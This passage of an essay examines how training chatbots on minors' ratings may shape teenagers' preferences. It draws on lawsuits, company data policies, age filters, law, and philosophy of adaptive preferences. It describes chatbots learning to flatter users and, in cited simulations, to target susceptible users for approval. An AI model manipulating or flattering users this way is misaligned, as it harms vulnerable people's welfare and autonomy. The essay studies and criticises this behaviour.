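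For a study of adolescence, the relevant age is the person's age when she wrote the message or gave the rating. Someone who was 16 in November 2023 is 19 now and probably has an adult account that contains three years of chats, including those from when she was 16. The announcement does not explain how the company will apply its age cutoff to such histories.

### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

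The best-known case against Character.AI concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in her complaint that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She settled the case, which left the allegations undecided. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI settled several suits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide this year.

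Even if a court had accepted all the claims, they would concern what chatbots wrote to particular teenagers, and a harmful reply can have many sources. The model may have learned it from fiction in its original training text. The person who created the character may have described it as possessive or seductive, or the model may have continued a pattern already in the conversation. Training on users' approval is another possible source, and a reader of the transcript can't tell which source produced the reply. As Jones notes, nobody outside the company knows whether Sewell's chats were used to train its models.

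### What engagement selects in a feed

Social-media companies ranked posts by predicted engagement long before chatbots became popular, and researchers can observe the result without access to a company's training data. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users in early 2023 about the posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them, and about the latest posts from accounts they followed.

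The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to political opponents, which people said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When posts were ranked by what each person said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but people may also have seen more of what they already agreed with.

This is much better evidence of misreporting than the complaints about HH, because the platform learned from the behaviour of the same people whose judgement contradicted it. It doesn't show whether the feed had changed their preferences. The participants were adults, and political posts on Twitter have little in common with a chatbot's reply to a 14-year-old.

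In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio published passages from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok that the state had tried to redact but left readable. According to the passages, TikTok had found that a user was likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos. It had also tested a tool that prompted teenagers to limit their time on the app, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted its documents misleadingly and out of context.

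The company's opponent in court chose which passages to quote. If the figures are accurate, though, they show that a platform could measure how one product change affected teenagers in particular. They do not show whether TikTok trained its ranking system differently on teenagers' behaviour, or whether the system changed what teenagers liked.

### What outsiders would need

To find out what minors' feedback does to a chatbot, an independent researcher would first need feedback labelled with the user's age when they gave it. The researcher could then train the same reward model several times, leaving out different people's feedback, and have each version score the same pairs of flattering and plain replies. With invented results:

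| Feedback used to train the reward model | Average lead of the flattering reply |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.90 points |
| Everyone's except minors' | 0.60 points |
| Everyone's except an equal amount from randomly chosen adults | 0.88 points |

The last row is necessary because removing any data can change a reward model a little. Leaving out minors' feedback lowers the lead by 0.30 points, while leaving out the same amount of adults' feedback lowers it by 0.02. Minors' ratings would account for an extra 0.28 points of the preference for flattery. The researcher would then have to train a chatbot with each reward model, since a difference in scores may have little effect on what the chatbot writes.

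Such a test also requires records of which feedback survived filtering, which models were trained on it and how much weight it had. Character.AI may have some of these records. According to the states' filings, as Jones describes them, the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of the source of each model's transferred training data and which consents applied.

A researcher could also give old versions of the chatbot the same messages from invented teenagers, such as Maya's account of her quarrel, and look for changes after the company added a new reward. OpenAI could compare HH with its predecessor. Character.AI could compare models trained before and after it barred minors from open-ended chat, although the company is bound to have changed other things in the same period. Even a complete set of these comparisons would show only how teenagers' feedback changes a chatbot. Measuring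 how the chatbot changes their preferences would still take a randomised trial.

Companies could do much of this work internally and publish only totals, so outsiders would not need to read anybody's chats. Character.AI may have only a short time to do it. Keeping minors' data out of the sale protects their privacy, but if the company then deletes the data, nobody will be able to retrain its models with and without it.

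## Philosophical arguments about preferences formed under influence

A randomised trial could show that a chatbot had changed what teenagers want, but not whether the change was bad for them. That is hardest to judge when they are pleased with the result. Suppose Maya was 14 when her best friend stopped answering her messages. She is now 16 and prefers the chatbot's company to other people's. She turns down invitations, finds her classmates tiring, and is glad to have found something she likes better. The hearts she gives the chatbot's replies accurately reflect what she wants. A critic of the chatbot has to explain what is wrong, which could be how her preference formed, its effect on her life, or how the company treated her.

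### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting to the options or pressures they face, often without noticing. In an old fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Judged by his own preferences, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to ask why a society should aim to give people what they want if their wants have already adjusted to what they can get.

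Elster contrasted the fox in the fable of the sour grapes with a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want less. Such a person wants to change their own desires and works towards doing so, which Elster called character planning. The fox's desires change through a process he neither chooses nor notices.

Maya resembles the fox if she came to find her classmates tiring because she had given up hope of being close to them. Her contentment would then be poor evidence that she loses nothing by having no friends. Elster suggested checking whether a preference survives when both options are available. One that comes from experience of both should survive, while an adaptive one tends to reverse once the missing option returns. If two classmates drew Maya into their group and she still preferred the chatbot after a term, her preference would look more like a judgement. The check is imperfect at her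 age, because she may be out of practice with friendship after two years with few friends, and the term could go badly for that reason.

The lack of a plan can't be the whole fault, since hardly any teenager decides to like football or a particular band, and most tastes form without anyone noticing. The fox's dislike of grapes is suspicious because it depends on his not being able to get them.

Elster also pointed out that if preferences adapt completely, satisfaction cannot guide a choice between policies, because people will be satisfied with whatever they get. In a hypothetical example, a company gives 1,000 teenagers a gushing chatbot and another 1,000 a frank one. A year later, each group rates its own chatbot 8 out of 10 and the other group's 5. Even if the gushing one scored 8.4 from its own users and the frank one 8.0, the difference could mean either that gushing serves teenagers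 better or that it makes them easier to please.

### Contentment as a measure of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to attack the idea that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Sen observed that people who have long been poor or subordinate may learn to want only what seems possible and to take pleasure in small mercies. A survey of their satisfaction would then understate how badly off they are. The argument has two premises:

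1. If welfare is getting what one wants, people who have stopped wanting something lose nothing by going without it.
2. Some people who have stopped wanting safety, schooling or enough food are badly off without them.

Welfare is therefore more than getting what one wants. Instead of measuring whether people get what they want, Nussbaum proposed measuring what they are able to do and to be, using a list of central capabilities that includes relationships with others.

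The second premise is harder to defend in Maya's case. Hunger damages people whether or not they mind it, but it is less obvious that a contented person needs friends. Nussbaum's list also protects opportunities, so an adult who could make friends but prefers not to still has everything the list requires. She allowed that a society may require children to use an opportunity, as it does with compulsory schooling. Her approach therefore gives more reason to worry about Maya at 16 than about a 40-year-old with the same habits.

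Defenders of preference satisfaction reply that many people who accept bad treatment still want something better but have judged that they can't get it without giving up too much. Terlazzo (2014), in *Children, Adults, and Adaptive Preferences*, imagines Elisa, a poor woman who eats only after her husband has had enough and often goes hungry. Elisa may do this because his physically demanding work supports the family. If she would gladly eat a full meal whenever there was enough for both, she hasn't come to want less, and a theory based on preferences can already count her as badly off.

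If Maya would put the chatbot aside as soon as her old friend called, she is in the same position as Elisa. Her heart reaction means that the chatbot was the best company available that evening, and a reward model that treats it as a preference for chatbots over friends gets her preference wrong. This is misreporting, which better questions could reveal. The reply does not help if she would ignore the call.

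Serene Khader's account covers that harder case. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) argues that a lack of autonomy is the wrong test for an adaptive preference, and that identifying one requires a theory of what is good for people. In her later book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she describes the problem as a failure to flourish and treats people in bad circumstances as agents making reasonable choices among poor options. Roughly, she counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that work against flourishing, and would probably change in better ones.

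A critic who follows Khader has to show that Maya's preference harms her, but not that she was duped or that her choice isn't really hers. The evidence of harm is thin. The British and American trials of chatbot use found little or no harm to adults' social lives, and neither included anyone of Maya's age or lasted two years. Somebody would also have to decide that friendship is part of a 16-year-old's basic flourishing even when she disagrees. Most parents would readily agree that it is, though they might find it harder to say how much friendship is enough.

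### Whether a preference's history can discredit it

Some philosophers doubt that adaptation is a defect. Donald Bruckner argues that adjusting what we want to fit our circumstances is often sensible, and that an adaptive preference can give a person as good a reason to act as any other preference if she would endorse it on reflection. A runner who can no longer race and comes to love walking has adapted, and nobody thinks her new pleasure is fake. Bruckner's *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) responds to Ben Colburn, who holds that preferences formed through covert influences are defective, and contends that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with them.

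Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if such preferences are a problem, which it leaves open, the reason is not that they are adaptive. In an invented comparison, Ana, also 16, has always been solitary and took to the chatbot at once, without any quarrel or disappointment beforehand. She and Maya now spend their evenings the same way and want the same things. If these evenings are bad for Maya, they are presumably bad for Ana too. A critic who thinks they suit Ana must explain how a different history could make them worse for Maya.

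The comparison is persuasive about the value of the preference, but the history still matters in other ways, including as evidence of what suits each person. Ana has preferred solitude in many settings, so her choice is good evidence that it suits her. Maya's choice followed a painful quarrel and two years with a chatbot trained to give replies that won approval. She might have come to like solitude whether or not it suited her.

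How a preference was formed also affects whether the company acted wrongly. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) gives the example of hypnotising a man without his consent so that he no longer wants whisky. His new preference may be an improvement, but the hypnotist has generally still wronged him. There is nothing wrong with putting him off whisky by explaining the evidence that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer. The company could likewise wrong Maya by the way it changed her preferences, even if she ended up better off.

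Bruckner's test of reflective endorsement has difficulties, some of which he acknowledges. Some kinds of reflection can't count, because a person can think hard and still endorse something irrational, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Maya's case adds another difficulty, because she may do her reflecting with the chatbot. If she asks whether she spends too much time with it and it reassures her, her endorsement comes partly from the influence she is trying to examine. She might well mistake the reassurance for an outside opinion, as many adults did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

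### When there was no earlier wish to give up

In Aesop's fable, a fox wants some grapes, can't reach them, and then calls them sour. Most accounts of adaptive preferences involve a similar adjustment to limited options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes people unconsciously accommodating their preferences to oppressive social conditions, and Terlazzo describes people who come to aspire to poor circumstances because they can't hope for better ones.

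Maya fits this pattern reasonably well because she had a close friend and lost her, but many adolescents wouldn't. Suppose Sam, who is 12, gets on with his classmates and starts using a chatbot for fun. He hasn't yet wanted a friend to confide in, as many people begin to in their teens. When he first has something to confide, he is already using the chatbot, and he comes to want a program as his confidant. Sam gave up no earlier preference, and the chatbot added to his options without taking any away.

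If something goes wrong for Sam, it happens in the opposite order from the fable, where the fox's options were limited first and his preferences followed. Sam's preference comes first, and his options may then shrink, because classmates stop inviting a boy who never comes and he gets less practice at being a friend. A researcher who checked whether Sam had other options when he began would find nothing wrong.

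Terlazzo's own theory, set out in *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, suits such cases better. Under this theory, any preference can count as autonomous, however unattractive to others, but it deserves full deference only if the person formed it after exposure to alternatives that were both live and valuable. The person need not have had an earlier wish. For Sam, this means asking whether confiding in a friend was a real possibility while his preference was forming, and an app mentioning friendship now and then wouldn't make it one.

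Terlazzo also argues that the literature has overlooked children. With adults, philosophers tend to recommend discussion instead of coercion, partly because reasonable people disagree about what is good and partly because the person in a difficult situation usually understands it best. Neither reason applies fully to children, and young children's disagreements about their own good are rarely reasonable. Adults therefore have to promote children's autonomy as well as respect it. Elisa may have good reasons for eating last, but her daughter could still grow up with more options.

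This changes what a company owes its users. It could respect an adult's settled liking for flattery and supply it, on the ground that the adult is entitled to it. The same policy towards Sam would treat an unformed preference as a finished one. But Terlazzo's argument is strongest for young children, and a 16-year-old can have reasons as good as Elisa's. Terlazzo also leaves open when coercion stops being permissible.

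### The right to an open future

In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". Adults have rights that a child can't yet exercise, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation. Feinberg argued that other people hold these rights in trust for the child and can violate them in advance. For example, cutting off a baby's legs violates the baby's right to walk down the pavement, even though the baby can't walk yet.

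His main test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, presents it as the case of a 15-year-old who was denied the right to decide on her own education. Keeping a teenager's future open can therefore conflict with letting her make the choice she wants now. Maya's parents might take away the chatbot to keep her future open, and Maya might object that she should decide how to spend her evenings.

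Millum reconstructs Feinberg's reasoning as follows. Adults' rights protect certain choices, so nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification. Children will have the same rights when they grow up. Making those choices for them will be wrong then, so it is wrong now. Millum rejects the final step, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. Feinberg's example of amputating a baby's legs doesn't support the argument either, since amputation violates a right to bodily integrity that the baby already has.

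Feinberg sometimes wrote as if a child's right to an open future required parents to keep as many options open as possible. Claudia Mills objected that this is neither possible nor desirable. A child who spends an afternoon practicing the violin can't spend it on something else, and a child who samples everything may never come to care deeply about one thing. On the strongest reading of the right, every hour of violin practice would violate it, as would every hour Maya spent with the chatbot.

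A moderate version, on which children are entitled to a reasonable range of options and skills, has more sensible implications. A chatbot would be objectionable if Maya reached 18 without having learned how to make friends or repair a friendship, but not merely because she preferred its company. Millum finds such modest claims plausible but argues that the right then adds nothing, since one first has to decide which options matter. His *No right to an open future* (2025) extends the criticism and concludes that children's interests and their other, uncontroversial rights can support whatever is justified in these claims.

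He also argues that an adult's right to autonomy doesn't forbid others to influence what the adult wants, or advertising and argument would both violate it. Shaping a child's preferences therefore can't violate the autonomy right she will later have as an adult. The method can still be wrong, as with hypnosis, or with sales techniques that trigger an automatic response against a customer's better judgement. Brainwashing a child is wrong because it stunts her ability to think for herself. Once an older child can make some decisions, her developing autonomy is a reason not to manipulate her, as an adult's autonomy would be.

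Applied to chatbots, Millum's argument concerns the replies that produced a preference rather than the preference itself. Maya has no grounds for complaint if she came to like the chatbot because it explained algebra well, but she does if it won her over by telling her that nobody else understood her. Training on hearts does not distinguish between these two kinds of reply when they earn the same number of hearts.

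### How much authority a teenager's choice has

If adults may steer teenagers in ways they may not steer each other, the reason affects who may do the steering. In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro (2003) distinguishes two common justifications that writers often confuse: that children can't make good choices, and that they can't make choices, good or bad, that are fully their own. She considers only the second satisfactory, because adults also choose badly and we don't usually think this entitles others to overrule them.

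In earlier work, Schapiro compared childhood to play. Children try on different identities before they have their own, and adolescents do so more earnestly but still provisionally. At 14, Maya might spend one month as a cynic and the next as a romantic. If she hearts cynical replies during the first month, she is trying something out, but the reward model records it as what she likes. A personalised chatbot could keep giving her cynical replies after she was ready to move on.

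Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, doubts that a firm identity, control over impulses, or having questioned the values one grew up with separates adults from adolescents, because many adults lack one or more of these. He cites the psychologist David Moshman, who knew of no form of knowledge or reasoning that was routine in adults but rare in adolescents, and who found that age explained surprisingly little of the variation among people over 12. A standard low enough to include nearly all adults would also include most 16-year-olds.

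Franklin-Hall argues that a person's stage of life itself affects whether others may restrict their choices. He distinguishes control over particular choices from authorship of a life, which concerns a person's main relationships, work and values. Restricting an adult interrupts a life she is already leading, while restricting a 15-year-old delays the start of one, and everyone knows the restriction will end in a few years. This is why a parent may be stricter with a 16-year-old than with a 22-year-old, even if the younger one is more mature. The delay also gives teenagers more freedom than adults have to explore possible futures without committing to one.

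Terlazzo (2015), in *Autonomy and Settling*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering well-being. Adults have settled on commitments that organise their lives, and interfering with those harms them in a way that interfering with a whim doesn't. She notes that having once been a Catholic matters to who a person is, even after she has left the Church, while having occasionally eaten kale doesn't. Children have had less chance to settle on such commitments. By 16, though, Maya's evenings with the chatbot may be closer to a commitment than to a whim, and her parents would be wrong to assume that taking the chatbot away does her no harm.

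Franklin-Hall's argument covers only restrictions that are sincerely meant to benefit the adolescent and can reasonably be expected to do so. It doesn't apply where she would do better to decide for herself, even if only by learning from a mistake, and it doesn't justify overriding her moral and religious convictions. A parent who limits Maya's chatbot use could meet these conditions, but a company that shaped her preferences to increase return visits could not. The company therefore can't defend itself by saying that adults make decisions for teenagers all the time.

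His distinction also suggests which kinds of influence deserve the most attention. Franklin-Hall writes that a man can be the author of his life even if advertisers routinely manipulate him and he spends much of each day satisfying a caffeine addiction. If training gave Maya a taste for exclamation marks, that would matter about as little, but changing whom she confides in could affect the relationships from which she builds an adult life.

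### Approval from a later self

Suppose that Maya is 30, still prefers the chatbot and is grateful to it. Her gratitude seems to be a strong defence of the chatbot's influence on her, because we often justify piano lessons and early bedtimes by saying that the child will be glad later.

L. A. Paul argues that "transformative experiences" change what a person cares about, and that nobody can know beforehand what they will be like. Paul imagines being invited to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but becoming vampires has changed what they care about. Similarly, an adult who is devoted to a chatbot can tell a 14-year-old what the devotion is like, but the experience has already changed the adult who is recommending it. The same is true of people who are devoted to their friends, so asking contented people won't settle which life is better.

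Elizabeth Harman argues that "I'll be glad I did it" can be true and still be a bad reason for doing it. A teenager who has a baby may come to love the child and be sincerely glad she had it, even though she had good reason to wait. Her gladness comes from an attachment that didn't exist when she chose. Maya's gratitude at 30 could be of this kind. She may treasure years of conversations even if they were no better than the friendships she missed.

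Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, draws on transformative experience to argue that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. On this view, Maya's judgments about her life at 14 and at 30 may both be right, so a company that quotes only the later one leaves out a judgment that may be equally valid.

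Richard Pettigrew offers a way to combine such judgements when a person faces a choice that will change her values. She gives each of her past, present and future selves a weight and chooses the life with the highest weighted average. With invented ratings:

| Who is judging | Life with close friends | Life centred on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Maya at 14 | 8 | 3 |
| The Maya who would exist at 30 in that life | 8 | 9 |

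If the later self has weight w, the life with friends always scores 8, and the life with the chatbot scores 3(1 − w) + 9w, or 3 + 6w. The life with the chatbot scores higher only if w is more than 5/6. Weights of 0 and 1 correspond roughly to the initial and final reward objectives in the formal models, and Pettigrew's method also allows any weight in between. Like those models, the method assumes that Maya's earlier and later selves use the same scale.

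The method is meant for someone choosing her own future, and it is less trustworthy when a company chooses for her. Suppose further training made the later Maya so attached to the chatbot that she rated her life 13 on an extended scale. The method would then favor the chatbot at any weight above one-half. A company could improve the result this way without giving the 14-year-old anything she wanted.

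One might give the later self's judgement less weight if she has little in common with the earlier one. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, and according to *Persons in Prospect*, he gave more importance to connections involving features that are distinctive of the person or that she values in herself. If Maya at 14 prized her loyalty to friends and has lost it by 30, her approval at 30 might count for less. But any 14-year-old will have changed a great deal by 30, so discounting later selves for being different would also discount the judgement of an adult who had grown up well.

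In her account of aspiration, Agnes Callard examines how a person takes part in changing her own values. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, a student might take a music course because she suspects she is missing something. She can't yet appreciate the music as she hopes to, but she is working towards it and knows her present reasons for taking the course are incomplete. She therefore helps to bring about her later love of music.

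Leo, the 13-year-old who shows his stories to a chatbot, would be aspiring if he asked for frank criticism because he wanted to become the kind of writer who can use it. A chatbot that praised him instead would please him but hinder that aim. Maya wanted comfort about a quarrel and came to prefer a program's company without ever aspiring to. Aspiration can't be a general requirement, since young children acquire most of their values before they could aspire to any, and teenagers can aspire to things that hurt them. But it does add the question of what sort of person the teenager is trying to become, which can't be determined from hearts.

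Later approval still deserves some weight; otherwise, gratitude to a demanding teacher wouldn't count either. It deserves more weight if the person has since lived with a real alternative and still approves after learning how the preference formed. If Maya at 30 had spent several years among good friends, knew that training had selected the chatbot's replies for approval, and still preferred the chatbot, a critic would have little reason left to object to the preference itself.

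### Parents, schools and friends do it too

The most serious objection to these arguments is that children never form their values without outside influence. Parents teach religion and manners before a child can consent, schools reward some ambitions over others, and friends can make a teenager ashamed of the music she likes. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a "liberal dilemma of childrearing": bringing up children seems to require shaping their values, but imposing one's idea of the good on other people is ethically suspect. Parents can't avoid the dilemma by staying neutral, since, as Millum notes, most people would criticise parents who declined to shape their child's moral sentiments. According to the objection, if parents may influence a child's values, a chatbot's influence can't be wrong merely because it is influence.

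That much is correct, so a critic must show that the chatbot's influence differs from other influences in a way that matters. Several of the proposed differences are weak.

Reversibility is one consideration in the chatbot's favour, because a child's first language and religious upbringing have more lasting effects than any that researchers have measured in chatbot users. The comparison would change if heavy use took up the years in which people usually learn to be close to each other, but nobody has measured whether it does.

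A chatbot's influence is also not obviously harder to resist than that of parents. Maya can close the app, whereas she can't move out of her parents' home. Teenagers do have long practice in arguing with their parents, who argue back and reveal that they are trying to influence them, while a chatbot that agrees with Maya gives her nothing to argue against. She is therefore less likely to resist it, though she still can, and the same is true of a charming friend.

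Transparency fares a little better. Children don't notice much of what they absorb at home, but they know who their parents are and can eventually work out what those parents believe. The values a chatbot picks up from hearts may not have been chosen by anyone, so there may be no statement of them. Disclosure might not protect Maya, since warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't reduce its effect on their opinions. But disclosure would help her parents or a regulator to object, and it would let Maya understand at 30 what had happened.

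Scale hardly affects how much a chatbot influences any one teenager, but it changes the other influences around her. Feinberg thought that a neutral state would ideally expose a child to the largest and most random assortment of influences. A child raised with one family's odd opinions hears other families' opinions at school. If Maya's classmates all confide in the same chatbot as she does, they are less likely to offer a different view of her quarrel. National curricula and television also reach millions, but a curriculum is usually public, and people can campaign to change it.

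Purpose seems the most promising difference between parents' influence and companies', though it needs restating. Parents can be selfish, and companies can sincerely want to help, as the makers of a mental health chatbot may. Friends influence each other with no educational purpose, and we don't usually think they do wrong by it. But parents usually have a way of noticing that their influence is going badly. A mother who has encouraged her daughter's independence and sees her becoming isolated can change course, even if the daughter insists that she is happy. Brighouse and Swift defend some parental shaping of values as part of a close relationship, though they acknowledge in *Family Values Reconsidered* that their account of parents' rights to do so is not entirely clear. The relationship they describe at least lets someone see how the child is doing.

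Training on approval corrects a harmful reply only if the reply lowers approval. If a reply makes Maya lonelier and she still hearts it, training reinforces the reply, and does so more strongly if loneliness leads her to give more hearts. Friends lack a parent's concern for her upbringing, but they get bored, take offence and expect her to listen in turn, which limits how far they will go to please her. A chatbot trained on hearts has no comparable limit unless the company builds one in, for example by measuring users' wellbeing separately from their approval and changing the training when the two diverge.

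## What companies and laws do with minors' feedback, and the alternatives

The simplest limit a company can set is to keep minors' conversations and ratings out of training. Microsoft does this for minors who are signed in to its Copilot chatbot. OpenAI trains on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI and Google can train on a conversation a user has rated, even if the user has turned training off.

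### Who trains on teenagers' chats

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13 and in August 2026 launched a mode for users under 18. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an outside assessment, reports that OpenAI can train on teenagers' chats, as it can on adults', unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

A parent who has linked an account to a teenager's can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's pages differ on whether it is on by default. *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as off in August 2026, but *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as enabled in November. The company may have changed the default, or the August page may have been wrong, since a screenshot in the original announcement, *Introducing parental controls*, already showed the setting on. Linking accounts is voluntary, and the teenager can undo it at any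 time, though the parent gets a notification.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if they have opted out of training. The page mentions parents' control over teenagers' chats but makes no exception for teenagers' ratings. If Maya's mother turned training off and Maya gave the reply about her friend a thumbs-up, the rule as written would allow OpenAI to train on her whole account of the quarrel.

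Google has a similar rule for its Gemini chatbot. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google trains on chats when a setting called "Keep activity" is on. When it is off, Google doesn't train on new chats unless the user sends feedback, in which case it can use the feedback and the last 24 hours of the user's chats. In March 2025, the setting was on by default for adults and off by default for users under 18, who could choose to turn it on. These defaults may have changed since.

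Microsoft tells young people that Copilot doesn't train AI models on their data. The exclusion seems broad enough to cover ratings, which matters because Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of what its models can learn from. Microsoft also excludes anyone who isn't signed in, so it avoids training on a child who uses Copilot on a shared computer without an account. Its staff may still read young people's conversations to improve the product, so minors could influence Copilot through the decisions staff make afterward.

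It is less clear how Meta and xAI treat a 15-year-old's ratings today. When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' public posts and their questions to its chatbot, it promised to leave out public data from under-18s' accounts. That promise did not clearly cover minors' conversations with the chatbot. xAI has allowed teenagers to use its chatbot, Grok, with a parent's permission, and has trained on users' chats unless they opt out.

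### How a company decides who is a minor

Any special rule for minors depends on identifying them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company puts people in teen mode if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals behind the estimate, such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. An adult mistaken for a teenager can leave teen mode by giving a live selfie or a government ID to an outside company, Persona. Google and Meta also estimate some users' ages from their behaviour instead of relying only on the birthdates they enter.

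OpenAI's age-detection system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that it had classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, the error would affect about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen mode. Those adults have a reason to report the mistake, but a teenager with an adult account has little reason to complain.

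Common Sense Media tested whether OpenAI would correct a false age. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts about locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. In some prompts, they said outright that they were 13. OpenAI didn't move any of the accounts to the teen mode. The test can't provide an error rate because it used only a few accounts for a short time, and the system might have moved them later.

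In the test, ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13 while OpenAI's system continued to treat the account as an adult's. A training filter that relied on the account label would have kept those conversations.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

An invented example shows how much feedback from minors could get past a filter. Of 1,000 users, 100 are minors. The filter catches 85% of the minors and wrongly removes 5% of the adults. That leaves 15 minors and 855 adults, so minors make up 15 of the remaining 870 users, or about 1.7%. In general, if minors are a share p of users, the filter catches a share c of them and wrongly removes a share f of adults, then

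minors' share afterwards = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The result is less reassuring for conversations that attract more minors, such as role-play with a popular character:

| Minors before filtering | Minors after filtering | Minors' share of reactions if they react twice as often as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 17.4% |

Even 1.7% may be enough to matter, because in Williams and colleagues' simulations a chatbot learned to target susceptible users who made up only 2% of the total. The comparison is loose, since the researchers made all of those users susceptible, while most minors who slip through a filter would not be. But targeting requires only that the users' feedback stays in the data and that the chatbot can recognise them from what they write. Both could be true of a 13-year-old with an adult account.

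The remaining minors also wouldn't be a random sample. A filter is most likely to miss teenagers whose use looks adult, perhaps because they are older, write well or are awake at night. The adults it removes may include teachers, parents and university students, who also write about school.

A company could use a much stricter age filter for training than for access. Putting an adult in a teen mode annoys the adult, but leaving an adult's ratings out of training doesn't inconvenience them. Suppose the company excluded every doubtful account, and this removed 95% of minors and 20% of adults. Minors would then make up 0.7% of the remaining users in the first case. A company with millions of ratings would probably still have enough, and nobody would have to upload an ID.

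Filtering new data doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Common Sense Media notes that when a user asks OpenAI to delete data, the company excludes it only from later training. Under OpenAI's rules, parental controls end when a user turns 18 and most other settings stay the same, but the company doesn't explain there whether it treats chats from before that birthday differently.

### What the law covers

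US federal law on children's privacy protects only children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, amended the main rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company that runs a service for children, or knows that a user is under 13, needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. The amendments also require separate consent before the company discloses that information to another company for training AI, and they bar it from keeping the information indefinitely.

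A chatbot company doesn't need the separate consent to train its own model, but it still needs the general consent. The FTC had proposed limits on using children's contact details to prompt them to return to a service, but left these out of the final rule. None of this protects Maya, who is 14. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media found that the company doesn't verify this when they sign up.

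The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, issued under the Digital Services Act, advise online platforms to give more weight to what minors deliberately tell them than to what the platforms infer from their behaviour. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors. They concern systems that recommend content on platforms such as social networks, so they don't clearly govern the training of a stand-alone chatbot. A chatbot company that followed the same principle would disregard Maya's twenty minutes of typing but still count her heart.

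China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. A company would need a user's separate consent to train on their conversations, and a guardian's consent to offer emotional companionship to a minor. If it suspected that a user was a minor, it would have to switch the account to a special mode and allow an appeal. The draft would also forbid companies from designing such services to replace social contact or make people dependent. This last provision comes closest to regulating influence itself. The others regulate permission, but a parent's consent doesn't change what a model learns from a minor's feedback.

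US regulators can also require a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In 2022 it settled another against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. Both companies had to delete the data and any models or algorithms they had built with it. The states objecting to Character.AI's sale relied on precedents like these.

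Unlike a ban on future use, such an order can undo past training. A company can delete Maya's row from a dataset, but it has no equally simple way to remove the row's effect from a finished model. However, destroying a large chatbot over a small share of its data would be expensive, and a regulator would first have to show that the company obtained the data unlawfully. If a company lawfully trained on thousands of 15-year-olds' ratings and produced a chatbot that flattered them, these precedents would not support an order to destroy it.

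### When adults decide what suits adolescents

Removing minors' feedback leaves adults to determine how a chatbot talks to minors. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, consider this a danger in itself. They imagine an adolescent who is anxious about her classmates and has concluded that everyone dislikes her. The chatbot could sympathise without questioning her conclusion, or it could ask what happened and suggest that she may have misread it. They argue that adult raters prefer the sympathetic reply because it seems kind and the raters never find out whether the adolescent has learned to cope six months later. Sympathy does adults little harm because they can already manage their emotions, but adolescents learn to by practising.

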